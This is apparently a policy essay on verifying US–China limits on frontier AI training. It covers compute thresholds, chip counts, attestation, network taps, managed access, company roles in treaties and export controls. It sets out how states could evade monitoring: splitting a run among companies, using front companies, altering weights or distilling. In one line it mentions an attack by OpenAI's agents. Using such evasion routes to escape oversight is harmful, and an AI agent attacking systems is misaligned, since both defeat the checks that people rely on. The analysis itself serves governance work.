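Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore start by measuring computation, much as nuclear inspectors start by weighing uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was an early attempt to apply lessons from nuclear verification to AI.

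Daley considers a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run that will use more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Each must also let the other monitor these runs. The agreement gives each government warning of the other's large runs without limiting what either can train. Daley thinks both could want this as long as neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

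National law would require developers, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence. If the records did not match, the secretariat could ask for managed access to the site.

### How much computation a run takes

Daley does not choose a threshold. Suppose it is 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. The computation in a run is

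C = N × R × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, R is each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the time in seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40 per cent of that is a realistic average. At that rate, a company with 30,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days.

A verifier who knows only how many chips a company has can calculate the most training it could have done, but needs evidence from inside the data centre to learn what it actually did.

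### Counting chips and finding buildings

The few companies that make advanced AI chips know who bought them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes supplementing their sales records with compulsory reporting by owners, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections, because some owners would not declare their chips. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total. If a country has two million H100s and the inventory misses 2 per cent, the missing 40,000 could pass the threshold in 72 days. Small errors in a very large stock also matter at the Rokkasho plutonium plant.

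Inspectors can use satellite images to look for unaccounted-for chips without any company's help. A site with 30,000 H100s draws roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling, so it needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which are visible from above. This method works less well if a developer can spread one training run over many small buildings.

### Inside the data centre

Training keeps chips busy day and night, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' working hours. Steady readings on a power meter can therefore be a sign of a training run, though a company could disguise one by scheduling other work overnight. Network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable, give better evidence because chips in a training run exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions.

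A verifier can also repeat a random sample of the recorded work on trusted machines and check that the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that used this method and network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such equipment, so it would benefit if the idea succeeded.

A developer's machines can make logs tamper-evident by turning each hour's record into a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, and sending only the string to the secretariat. Nobody can work out the record from the string, but anyone who later sees the record can check that it produces the same string, so the developer can't change the record afterwards without being detected. The developer could still have lied in the original record, so hardware that both sides trust has to produce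 the commitments.

Hardware attestation is one way to verify limits on AI training. The chip signs a statement about which code it ran, using a secret key that its maker built in. Recent Nvidia chips already support a version of this, called confidential computing, for customers who don't want their cloud company to see their data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it is probably secure enough for commercial models, but is not confident it would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that commercial designs are not secure enough because chip makers hurry new products to market and customers are poorly equipped to judge the security of those products.

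A government may also distrust the maker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two security processors, one made by each side, and having it shut down if they disagree. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart at random. If they examine a share s of all devices and n have been altered, they find at least one with probability

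1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

provided that a close examination always reveals tampering. If they examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered ones. They would almost certainly catch the 30,000 needed for the run above. But a spy who only wants to smuggle out a finished model may need just one.

Managed access comes last, and would let inspectors check serial numbers, follow cables and test the meters. They would need to get in quickly because, as Daley points out, finding a run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. A government can take 108 hours to admit chemical inspectors to a site. That delay would use up less than 5 per cent of a 96-day training run, but almost half of the same run on 300,000 chips, which would take under ten days.

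| Method | What it can prove | What else a rival learns | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The most computation a company could perform | How quickly the country could expand its computing, and where supplies are short | Chip makers and owners |
| Satellite images | That a large site exists | Little that it could not already find out | Nobody |
| Power meters and network taps | Whether many chips are probably working on one job | Outages, customer demand and the pace of experiments | The data centre's operator, often a cloud company |
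| Tamper-evident logs | That nobody has changed the record since | Almost nothing until someone opens the record | The developer and the operator |
| Hardware attestation | Which code a chip ran | When a company changes its software | The chip maker, the developer and the operator |
| Managed access | That the equipment matches the declaration | The site's layout and its security | The developer and the operator |

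### A run split among four companies

Because the threshold applies to a single run, companies might avoid it by splitting a run among themselves. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster. If one unit is 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 100 units. Suppose a government wants a model that takes 240 units to train, and has four companies do 80, 70, 60 and 30 units of the training in the same quarter. Each part is below 100 units, so no company declares anything.

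The secretariat could start by accounting for each company's computing much as inspectors account for uranium. It would take the total computing that the company's chips could have done and subtract work for customers, other recorded uses and idle time.

| Company | Capacity | Work for customers | Other uses and idle time | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 180 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
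| C | 150 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 710 | 370 | 100 | 240 |

The balance accounts for 240 units of training but doesn't show how many models that training produced. Four unrelated models of these sizes would be legal, so the secretariat needs each model's history. Suppose A trains the model, then passes the weights to B. If the logs include a commitment to the weights at the start and end of every run, B's first entry matches A's last, and the secretariat can add A's 80 units to B's 70. Under a rule that counts all the computation a model has ever received, B would have to declare before starting, because the model would cross the threshold 20 units into B's work. If the four companies trained the model simultaneously, they would have to keep exchanging updates, and network taps could detect the traffic between their sites.

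B could get round this by changing a few weights before it starts training, so that the commitments no longer match. To prevent this, the agreement could treat any model without a recorded history as having already reached the threshold, though this would also burden a start-up that had downloaded a free model. B could instead train a new model on the answers of A's model, a method called distillation, without receiving any weights. Negotiators would have to decide whether the computation used to produce those answers counts towards the threshold.

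All of this requires companies to record runs far below the threshold. If they have to record every run above one unit, a group trying to hide a 240-unit run must split it into more than 240 pieces.

The companies might not know they were taking part. A ministry could rent chips from four cloud companies through four front companies, and each cloud company would see an ordinary customer. Competing cloud companies don't share customer lists, so only a government or the secretariat could add up the parts, and it would need figures from every country involved. If A and B ran their parts in countries outside the agreement, the secretariat would find 90 units and conclude everyone had obeyed.

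### How ready is the technology?

The most thorough assessment is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford. It evaluates how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement, both immediately and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
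| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Daley's agreement belongs in the fourth row. To verify it, Harack and colleagues would add a neutral data centre that the two governments build and guard together. The developer's machines produce commitments as they work. Later the developer brings the full records to the neutral site, where computers check them against the commitments and test whether the run broke the rules. The computers release only the result, so neither government sees the records. The tests can stay secret too, so the developer can't prepare for them.

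Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about devices placed on the network than about new features inside chips. Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to help design the chip features, and it would take several years to get enough of the new chips into use. Nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A network device can use older technology that both sides could manufacture together, perhaps after several months of focused work.

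Their estimates are judgements that nobody has tested at scale. The group's pessimistic technical assumptions make them more credible. These include that developers can train models across scattered sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. The group is more hopeful about politics, since its five-year figure holds only if governments make the effort.

The experiments so far are encouraging but small. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. According to Amodo, a start-up called Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish the results, including failures. But a rack holds a few dozen chips, and none of these participants was trying to hide a military programme. Jeremie Harris,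 who advises the US government on AI risk, said in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today. The Oxford group also answered "no" for 2025.

The companies seem willing to help. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chemical companies similarly helped to test their own inspection rules. However, it is easier for AI companies to ask for research than to accept network taps.

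### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute, want to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The lower threshold makes it hard to hide a large run by splitting it into smaller ones.

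Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would pass the lower threshold in about 18 days but take almost five years to reach the upper one. To reach it sooner, a secret developer would need many such clusters working together unnoticed.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and would begin by checking whether a company was training new models or only running existing ones. Later, tamper-resistant features inside the chips could replace some of the visits. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted runs used only approved methods. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough that governments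 could plausibly keep track of them. Governments would then be monitoring scientists' ideas, which goes well beyond anything in the chemical treaty.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, and they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. Daley's agreement could be one of these. It is also less vulnerable to mistakes than a ban, because a government loses a warning if the secretariat misses a training run, whereas a ban may have failed if inspectors miss even one.

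### Secrecy and doubt

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes how similar monitoring an agreement is to gathering intelligence. Daley builds on this and on Coe and Vaynman's point that access which proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. He argues that in AI, fear of espionage and doubt about compliance make each other worse. A government that fears espionage restricts what it hands over. The other side is then less sure that this government is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage.

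AI can help the secretariat detect a hidden training run faster, but it can also help a rival combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a developer will finish its next model. A government has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data with the tools available in ten years.

The demand for stricter proof has a precedent. During negotiations on nuclear testing, opponents of a ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. In a debate over AI, a senator could likewise cite the split run to argue that no agreement is verifiable, even though four companies and their staff would have to keep the secret.

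Daley's remedy is "filterability". The secretariat should learn whether the inspected side is complying and as little else as possible, and the inspected side should be able to check what the secretariat collected and kept. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state, but he does not show that the loop must end in failure. If each added measure removes more doubt than it adds fear, the two sides can settle on a level of access that both accept, as Washington and Moscow did with inspectors at each other's missile plants.

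In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon give similar advice based on nuclear experience. They warn governments against planning around the worst case, urge careful work on definitions, and want technical experts to start work before an agreement looks likely. American and Soviet scientists did such early work in 1988, when each team measured a nuclear test on the other country's territory. Panda and McKeon also think political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones.

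They criticize writers on AI for confusing two kinds of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks civilian nuclear material inside a country, while arms control inspectors check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Daley's agreement needs both kinds of checks because it is between rivals and covers what happens inside civilian companies. The accounts have to be as detailed as a nuclear plant's, and each government has to believe the other's accounts.

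### What private ownership adds

Like the drug companies in 2001, a frontier developer may refuse access that its government would grant, to protect its trade secrets. Beijing might learn nothing about the US Navy from a record of how the developer trained its latest model, but that record could still be worth billions of dollars to Google. A government may also refuse access that a company would grant. For example, a cloud company might be willing to show its logs when the Pentagon, as one of its customers, is not.

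Most of the computing in a large cloud company's data centres is done for customers who are not party to the agreement. A network tap there could copy traffic from hospitals and banks. The company has promised those customers confidentiality, and European privacy law restricts what data it can send abroad. Taps that keep only cryptographic commitments to the data would reduce the problem, but customers would have to trust that the taps keep nothing else.

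American search law is a further difficulty, because Daley's agreement depends on continuous records. For the chemical treaty, Congress arranged occasional visits, with a warrant if the owner refuses. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police look at hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, but hotels still had to keep the registers. By analogy, Congress could probably require developers to keep logs, but would have to let them challenge a demand to hand the logs over, and a challenge could outlast a ten-day training run. Courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but AI has no such history of regulation. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1984 that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that it promised to protect. If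 Congress created a licence, it could avoid some of these disputes by making consent to monitoring a condition of holding one.

Companies also work across borders. Chinese developers have reportedly trained models in South-East Asia on Nvidia chips that they could not import. The agreement would miss these runs if it covered only computers on American and Chinese territory, but extending it to every computer that an American or Chinese company owns or rents would require host countries to admit inspectors. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so an American firm there could face conflicting orders.

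The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues that American and Chinese law would make any such agreement one-sided. It says American companies would obey because courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This is a good reason to distrust an agreement that relies on each country to police its own companies, but it is a weaker objection to Daley's agreement, which lets the secretariat compare Chinese logs with chip counts and satellite images. The institute also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons to count and cap. Daley's agreement sets no caps, but it does require counting chips.

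### Where private ownership helps

Many records that companies already keep for business reasons would be useful to a verifier. Cloud companies meter chips by the hour to bill their customers, chip makers record sales, electricity suppliers send invoices, and insurers want to know what a data center contains. At Scher and colleagues' price, 30,000 H100 chips would cost about $940 million, which a company would have trouble hiding from its accountants. Outside auditors already check the accounts of listed companies, and executives who falsify them can go to prison. Some developers now also allow embedded evaluators, who might notice an undeclared training run.

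A secret military project would leave fewer traces than a private one, because the government would own the chips, classify the bills and pay the auditors. To hide a training run in a private data centre, the government would need several firms with different interests to stay silent, along with employees who might leave for a competitor.

These records have gaps, however. An invoice shows how many hours of computing a customer used, but seldom what for, and a developer that trains on its own chips has no invoices for that work. Auditors look for missing money, so they would have no reason to check whether two models shared a training history. The records also count as independent evidence only if the firms are independent of the state. Chinese officials can tell a cloud company what to write in its accounts, so Washington would have less reason to trust those accounts than Beijing would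 have to trust an American company's.

Companies also have commercial reasons to install the equipment. Harack notes that customers might pay for proof of which model is answering them, or proof that nobody has copied their data. He adds that companies could use one system to show compliance with many laws. If he is right, much of the hardware could be in place before any treaty. It would meet the standards of commercial customers, but a rival state would want something much harder to break.

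### Computation and capability

The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The secretariat could confirm that a developer had used 10²⁶ operations without learning whether it had built a medical assistant or a hacking tool. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar one that the treaty allowed. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's weights give no comparable outward sign of how it will behave.

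Developers also keep finding ways to improve models with less training computation. A company can improve an existing model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, with no new training run to declare. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting problems, which makes training harder to distinguish from answering users' questions using power meters and network taps. Daley accepts that training computation will not remain a good proxy forever, and thinks governments would have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

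Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a company could train it in 96 days with about 1,100 H100s instead of 30,000. Single inventions can cause larger jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

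A fixed threshold would therefore let increasingly capable models go undeclared. If the two governments lowered it by two thirds each year to keep up, they would soon be monitoring universities and ordinary businesses, which don't have large teams of compliance lawyers and may never have heard of the agreement.

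## Can companies be parties to an arms control agreement?

Under the agreement Daley proposes, companies would keep the records and admit the inspectors, but only the United States and China would sign. Governments have always signed arms control treaties themselves, even when private firms had to do most of the work.

A party to a treaty has obligations to the other parties, which can retaliate if it violates the treaty. A company that implements a treaty has obligations to its own government, under national law, and can refuse only by breaking that law or challenging it in court. A company that signs a voluntary code makes a public promise that usually nobody can enforce.

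### Why companies cannot sign treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. International organisations such as the United Nations can also make treaties, but companies cannot, and a contract between a company and a government is not a treaty. In 1933 the Anglo-Persian Oil Company signed an agreement with Iran to extract its oil. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, Britain told the International Court of Justice that the agreement was also a treaty between the two governments. The court ruled in 1952 that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, although the British government owned most of the company's shares.

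The rule also has a practical basis. If one party seriously breaks an arms control treaty, the others can suspend their obligations. Suppose five American developers signed an agreement with China to limit training, and one developer cheated. China could drop its own limit, but that would punish the four developers that had complied, along with everyone else in the United States.

Governments apply arms control treaties to companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. In the United States, a treaty like this usually has no effect on companies until Congress passes a law to carry it out, and the courts then decide how far that law reaches. Prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the American chemical weapons law for smearing irritant chemicals on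 the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a crime.

A government cannot use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty. If an American court struck down the inspection rules for an AI treaty with China, the United States would still be violating the treaty. Before signing, the US government would therefore have to agree with Congress and the developers on what it could enforce.

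### Five codes that companies did sign

| Code | Signatories | Main duties | Monitoring | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor exporters' principles (2011) | Nine or ten vendors at first, twelve by 2016 | Standards for safety, security, the environment, nonproliferation, ethics and accident compensation | Each company's own procedures, and periodic meetings | None specified |
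| Private security code (2010) | 58 companies at first, about 700 by 2013 | Limits on the use of force; vetting, training and incident reports | Since 2013, an association that certifies companies and hears complaints | Suspension or expulsion from the association, and possibly lost contracts |
| Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2018) | 34 companies at first, later more than 150 | Protect all customers; do not help governments attack innocent civilians or businesses | No outside monitor | None specified |
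| Seoul commitments on frontier AI (2024) | 16 developers at first, later 20 | Publish limits on severe risks; do not develop or release a model that would exceed them | Mostly the companies' own publications | None specified |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | Each company's auditor and board committee | No formal penalty |

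The reactor exporters' principles are the closest nuclear precedent. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, brought the vendors together in 2008, and they took three years to agree on a text. According to JAIF's *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), vendors commit to obey the laws of the selling and buying countries and to follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Much of the text therefore repeats what governments already asked for, although Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* says the principles often go further than national law. Each vendor applied them through its internal procedures, and the vendors met periodically to review progress (JAIF, 2020).

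World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* reported that the first signatories included every current exporter of reactors. They included a Russian company but no Chinese one, so the code did not cover the industry's most disputed sales, the reactors China was then building in Pakistan, which several governments thought broke the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Carnegie suspended its project in 2016. Westinghouse, one of the signatories, went bankrupt the next year, and AREVA, another, sold its reactor business to the French utility EDF. A corporate promise can disappear when the company is broken up or sold, unlike a state's treaties, which normally survive a change of government.

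The private security code has been stronger because customers and governments gave it some force. In 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater shot and killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad. Governments responded with a document setting out states' existing legal duties regarding such companies, and the companies then signed a code of their own. Since 2013 an association has overseen the code, with board seats shared equally among companies, governments and civil society groups. Most companies that had signed the code did not join the association, which charges fees and sends monitors. But the US State Department said it would make membership a condition of bidding for its main contracts to guard diplomats, and Swiss law requires security companies that operate abroad from Switzerland to sign the code.

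Government buyers could strengthen an AI code in the same way. But in 2026, the Pentagon used its power as a customer to punish Anthropic for keeping limits on how its models could be used.

Microsoft led the Cybersecurity Tech Accord a year after its president, Brad Smith, had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state hacking. Under the accord's central promise, each company decides for itself who counts as innocent. A signatory that joined President Trump's programme for hacking foreign criminals could say it was keeping that promise, and no outside body would review the claim.

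Companies from both rival states made the Seoul commitments, including Zhipu from China and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the United States. They agreed to publish their frameworks for severe risks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Several missed the deadline and faced no penalty. The companies also promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their chosen limits. Anthropic's decision a year after the Paris summit to drop its pledge to pause appears to conflict with that promise. But each company sets its own limits, and no one is responsible for judging whether it has broken them.

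### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and to stop them from breaking into other systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. The Accord therefore leaves out two large cloud companies that hold some of the best records of what other developers do.

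The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories are to work out standards at regular meetings. According to CNA, in December they set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. So the auditors may start work before there is an agreed minimum to check against. Independent board committees will "aim" to review compliance by the same January date.

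Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Amodei's description is more accurate, because the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal way to enforce the Accord, but notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about its conduct, and has brought dozens of cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary agreements on transferring personal data from Europe. It is easier to show that a company broke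 a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December than a vague promise to have good controls. The dates set in December may therefore give the Accord more legal force than anything on the page that Trump signed. But the FTC is an American agency acting for American consumers, and China could not bring a complaint under the Accord.

### Expertise without authority

Sofi argues that AI companies are assessing chemical weapons risks without oversight from the international body that knows most about these weapons. In 2026 Anthropic advertised for a manager to assess whether its models could help someone make chemical weapons or explosives, and OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post. That body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has 193 member states and decades of experience. In March it reported that AI lets researchers find ways to make chemicals faster and with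 less expertise. But it cannot require an AI company to submit its tests for review, disclose how its models performed, or consult anyone before releasing a new model. Sofi wants developers to be required to send their test results to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

As Sofi points out, the OPCW has no direct authority over AI companies, but it has none over chemical companies either. It oversees chemical companies through their host governments' treaty duties and national laws, and AI has no equivalent of either. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations about chemicals and the plants that make them, not about software that gives advice on them. Member states could agree to add AI tests, but each would then need a law to collect the results. They would also have to restrict access to the results, because a detailed account of which questions a model answers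 about nerve agents would help anyone trying to make them, including some member governments.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), written at a research sprint run by Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes building up such authority gradually. It examines 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements among several states, they did so in 53 per cent, and treaty organisations or other outside bodies did the rest. Such bodies ran 21 per cent of all the arrangements, but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, which are held when one party suspects another of cheating. The paper recommends that governments first oversee AI labs directly under bilateral agreements while preparing for an international inspectorate.

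The data support the second half of this advice better than the first. When two states inspect each other, each can retaliate if the other refuses, and each has something to hide. A lab cannot inspect its government. The historical record therefore supports American and Chinese officials inspecting each other's labs, which Chennery and colleagues do not propose for the near term. It provides little evidence about a government overseeing a lab at home, since none of the 31 agreements involved AI labs. The figures also count provisions that negotiators wrote down but no one used, such as the chemical treaty's challenge inspections.

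Individual governments are nevertheless already overseeing labs. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the US Commerce Department test early versions of their models. In June 2026 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic that gives the Commission access to the Mythos model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A foreign authority thus negotiated directly with an American company. China could hardly expect the same terms, and a company that offered them would in practice need the US government's permission.

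### The case for a seat

Companies have technical knowledge that negotiators need. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that diplomats are unprepared for AI because it offers nothing like the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors rely on. They therefore want AI researchers to lead the technical work on arms control. Many of the best-informed researchers work for developers, though Fujimoto and Benz work at an American government laboratory. Chemical companies advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention without becoming parties to it.

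Companies can also act faster than diplomats. Six of them signed the White House Accord eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, while governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the companies were quick partly because they left out the hardest questions, such as who inspects whom and what happens to a company that breaks the agreement.

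A better argument for making companies parties is that they control the facts. Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had kept silent about it, and developers who resented an agreement would often withhold such information. But companies don't have to be parties to be consulted, which could reduce that resentment, or to be legally required to report, which would deal with the remaining cases.

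### The case against

Companies that help write the rules can shape them in their own favor. In August the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies, and kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Start-ups cannot easily comply with standards they are not allowed to read, and rival states have no reason to trust those standards.

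An agreement between companies would also lack voters' consent. A treaty that the US Senate approves has the consent of politicians whom voters can remove, but shareholders choose a company's directors, and some founders hold enough votes to ignore the other shareholders. People in other countries might feel even less represented. Amodei proposed that developers in democracies coordinate first. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026). The complaint is fair because the proposal was partly meant to keep China behind, though China Daily speaks for a government with its own interest in the race.

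Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. On 18 September four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes subscriptions worth less (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit relies heavily on the executives' public replies to Amodei's essay of 12 September. It may fail, because American courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and praising a rival's essay is not necessarily agreeing to anything. But if companies signed a joint limit on training, that document would be evidence of an agreement.

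Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and the administration sees the request as a way to keep competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

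Whoever is right about the exemption, the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. They may also obey it once it passes. American developers would therefore run much less legal risk by jointly asking Washington to negotiate a limit on training, and then all complying with it, than by agreeing on the same limit among themselves.

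The companies also cannot compel anyone. In June, the US government was able to use export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market, as Fortune reports, but no developer could do that to a competitor. OpenAI also could not guarantee to China that the Pentagon would not train its own model, or that Congress would not order OpenAI to resume work.

Adding companies as parties could also make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose two governments are each 70 per cent likely to accept a draft, and every party decides independently. The chance that both governments accept is 49 per cent. If five developers must also agree, and each is 90 per cent likely to, the chance falls to about 29 per cent. If the developers had no veto, a government could consult them and still overrule one that refused.

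### Roles that companies can fill

Companies can advise negotiators, test inspection methods, keep records and carry out the rules under national law. They can also vote on a treaty's text without becoming parties to it. Each member country of the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, can send two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual conference. Every delegate votes on new treaties about working conditions, but only governments can ratify them. A treaty needs two thirds of the votes to pass, so employers, with a quarter of the delegates, can influence the text but cannot block it alone. An AI body could give developers a similar share of the votes on technical standards, and give another share to independent scientists or users.

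A company can also sign a binding contract under a treaty. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed outside national waters needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a member state. The Authority can inspect the company's work, fine the company, and suspend or end the contract for serious violations. The sponsoring state must take reasonable care to make the company comply. A frontier developer could sign a similar contract with the secretariat in Daley's agreement, as a condition of a licence from its own government. The secretariat could then act against the developer directly, and the government would remain answerable to the other side.

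Such a contract works only if the company cannot find a more lenient government. The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, held exploration contracts with the Seabed Authority through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In April 2025 its American subsidiary asked the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine the same part of the Pacific without the Authority's approval.

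## Can nonproliferation controls hold technology that companies sell?

A government can restrict what a company sells abroad without the company's consent. Nonproliferation has long relied on export restrictions, because private firms make much of the equipment that a nuclear programme needs. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only states, and each state has to control its own firms. In the 1980s and 1990s, a network of private suppliers took advantage of states that did not control theirs.

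### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

After A. Q. Khan brought Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, he bought parts for the country's programme from European companies. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, and his network split the work among workshops in several countries and ran the trade through Dubai. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, made thousands of parts for about $3.4 million. The company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police cleared it.

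In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German ship diverted to Italy, where officials found Scomi's parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon. Malaysia had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but had no general law requiring a licence to export such parts.

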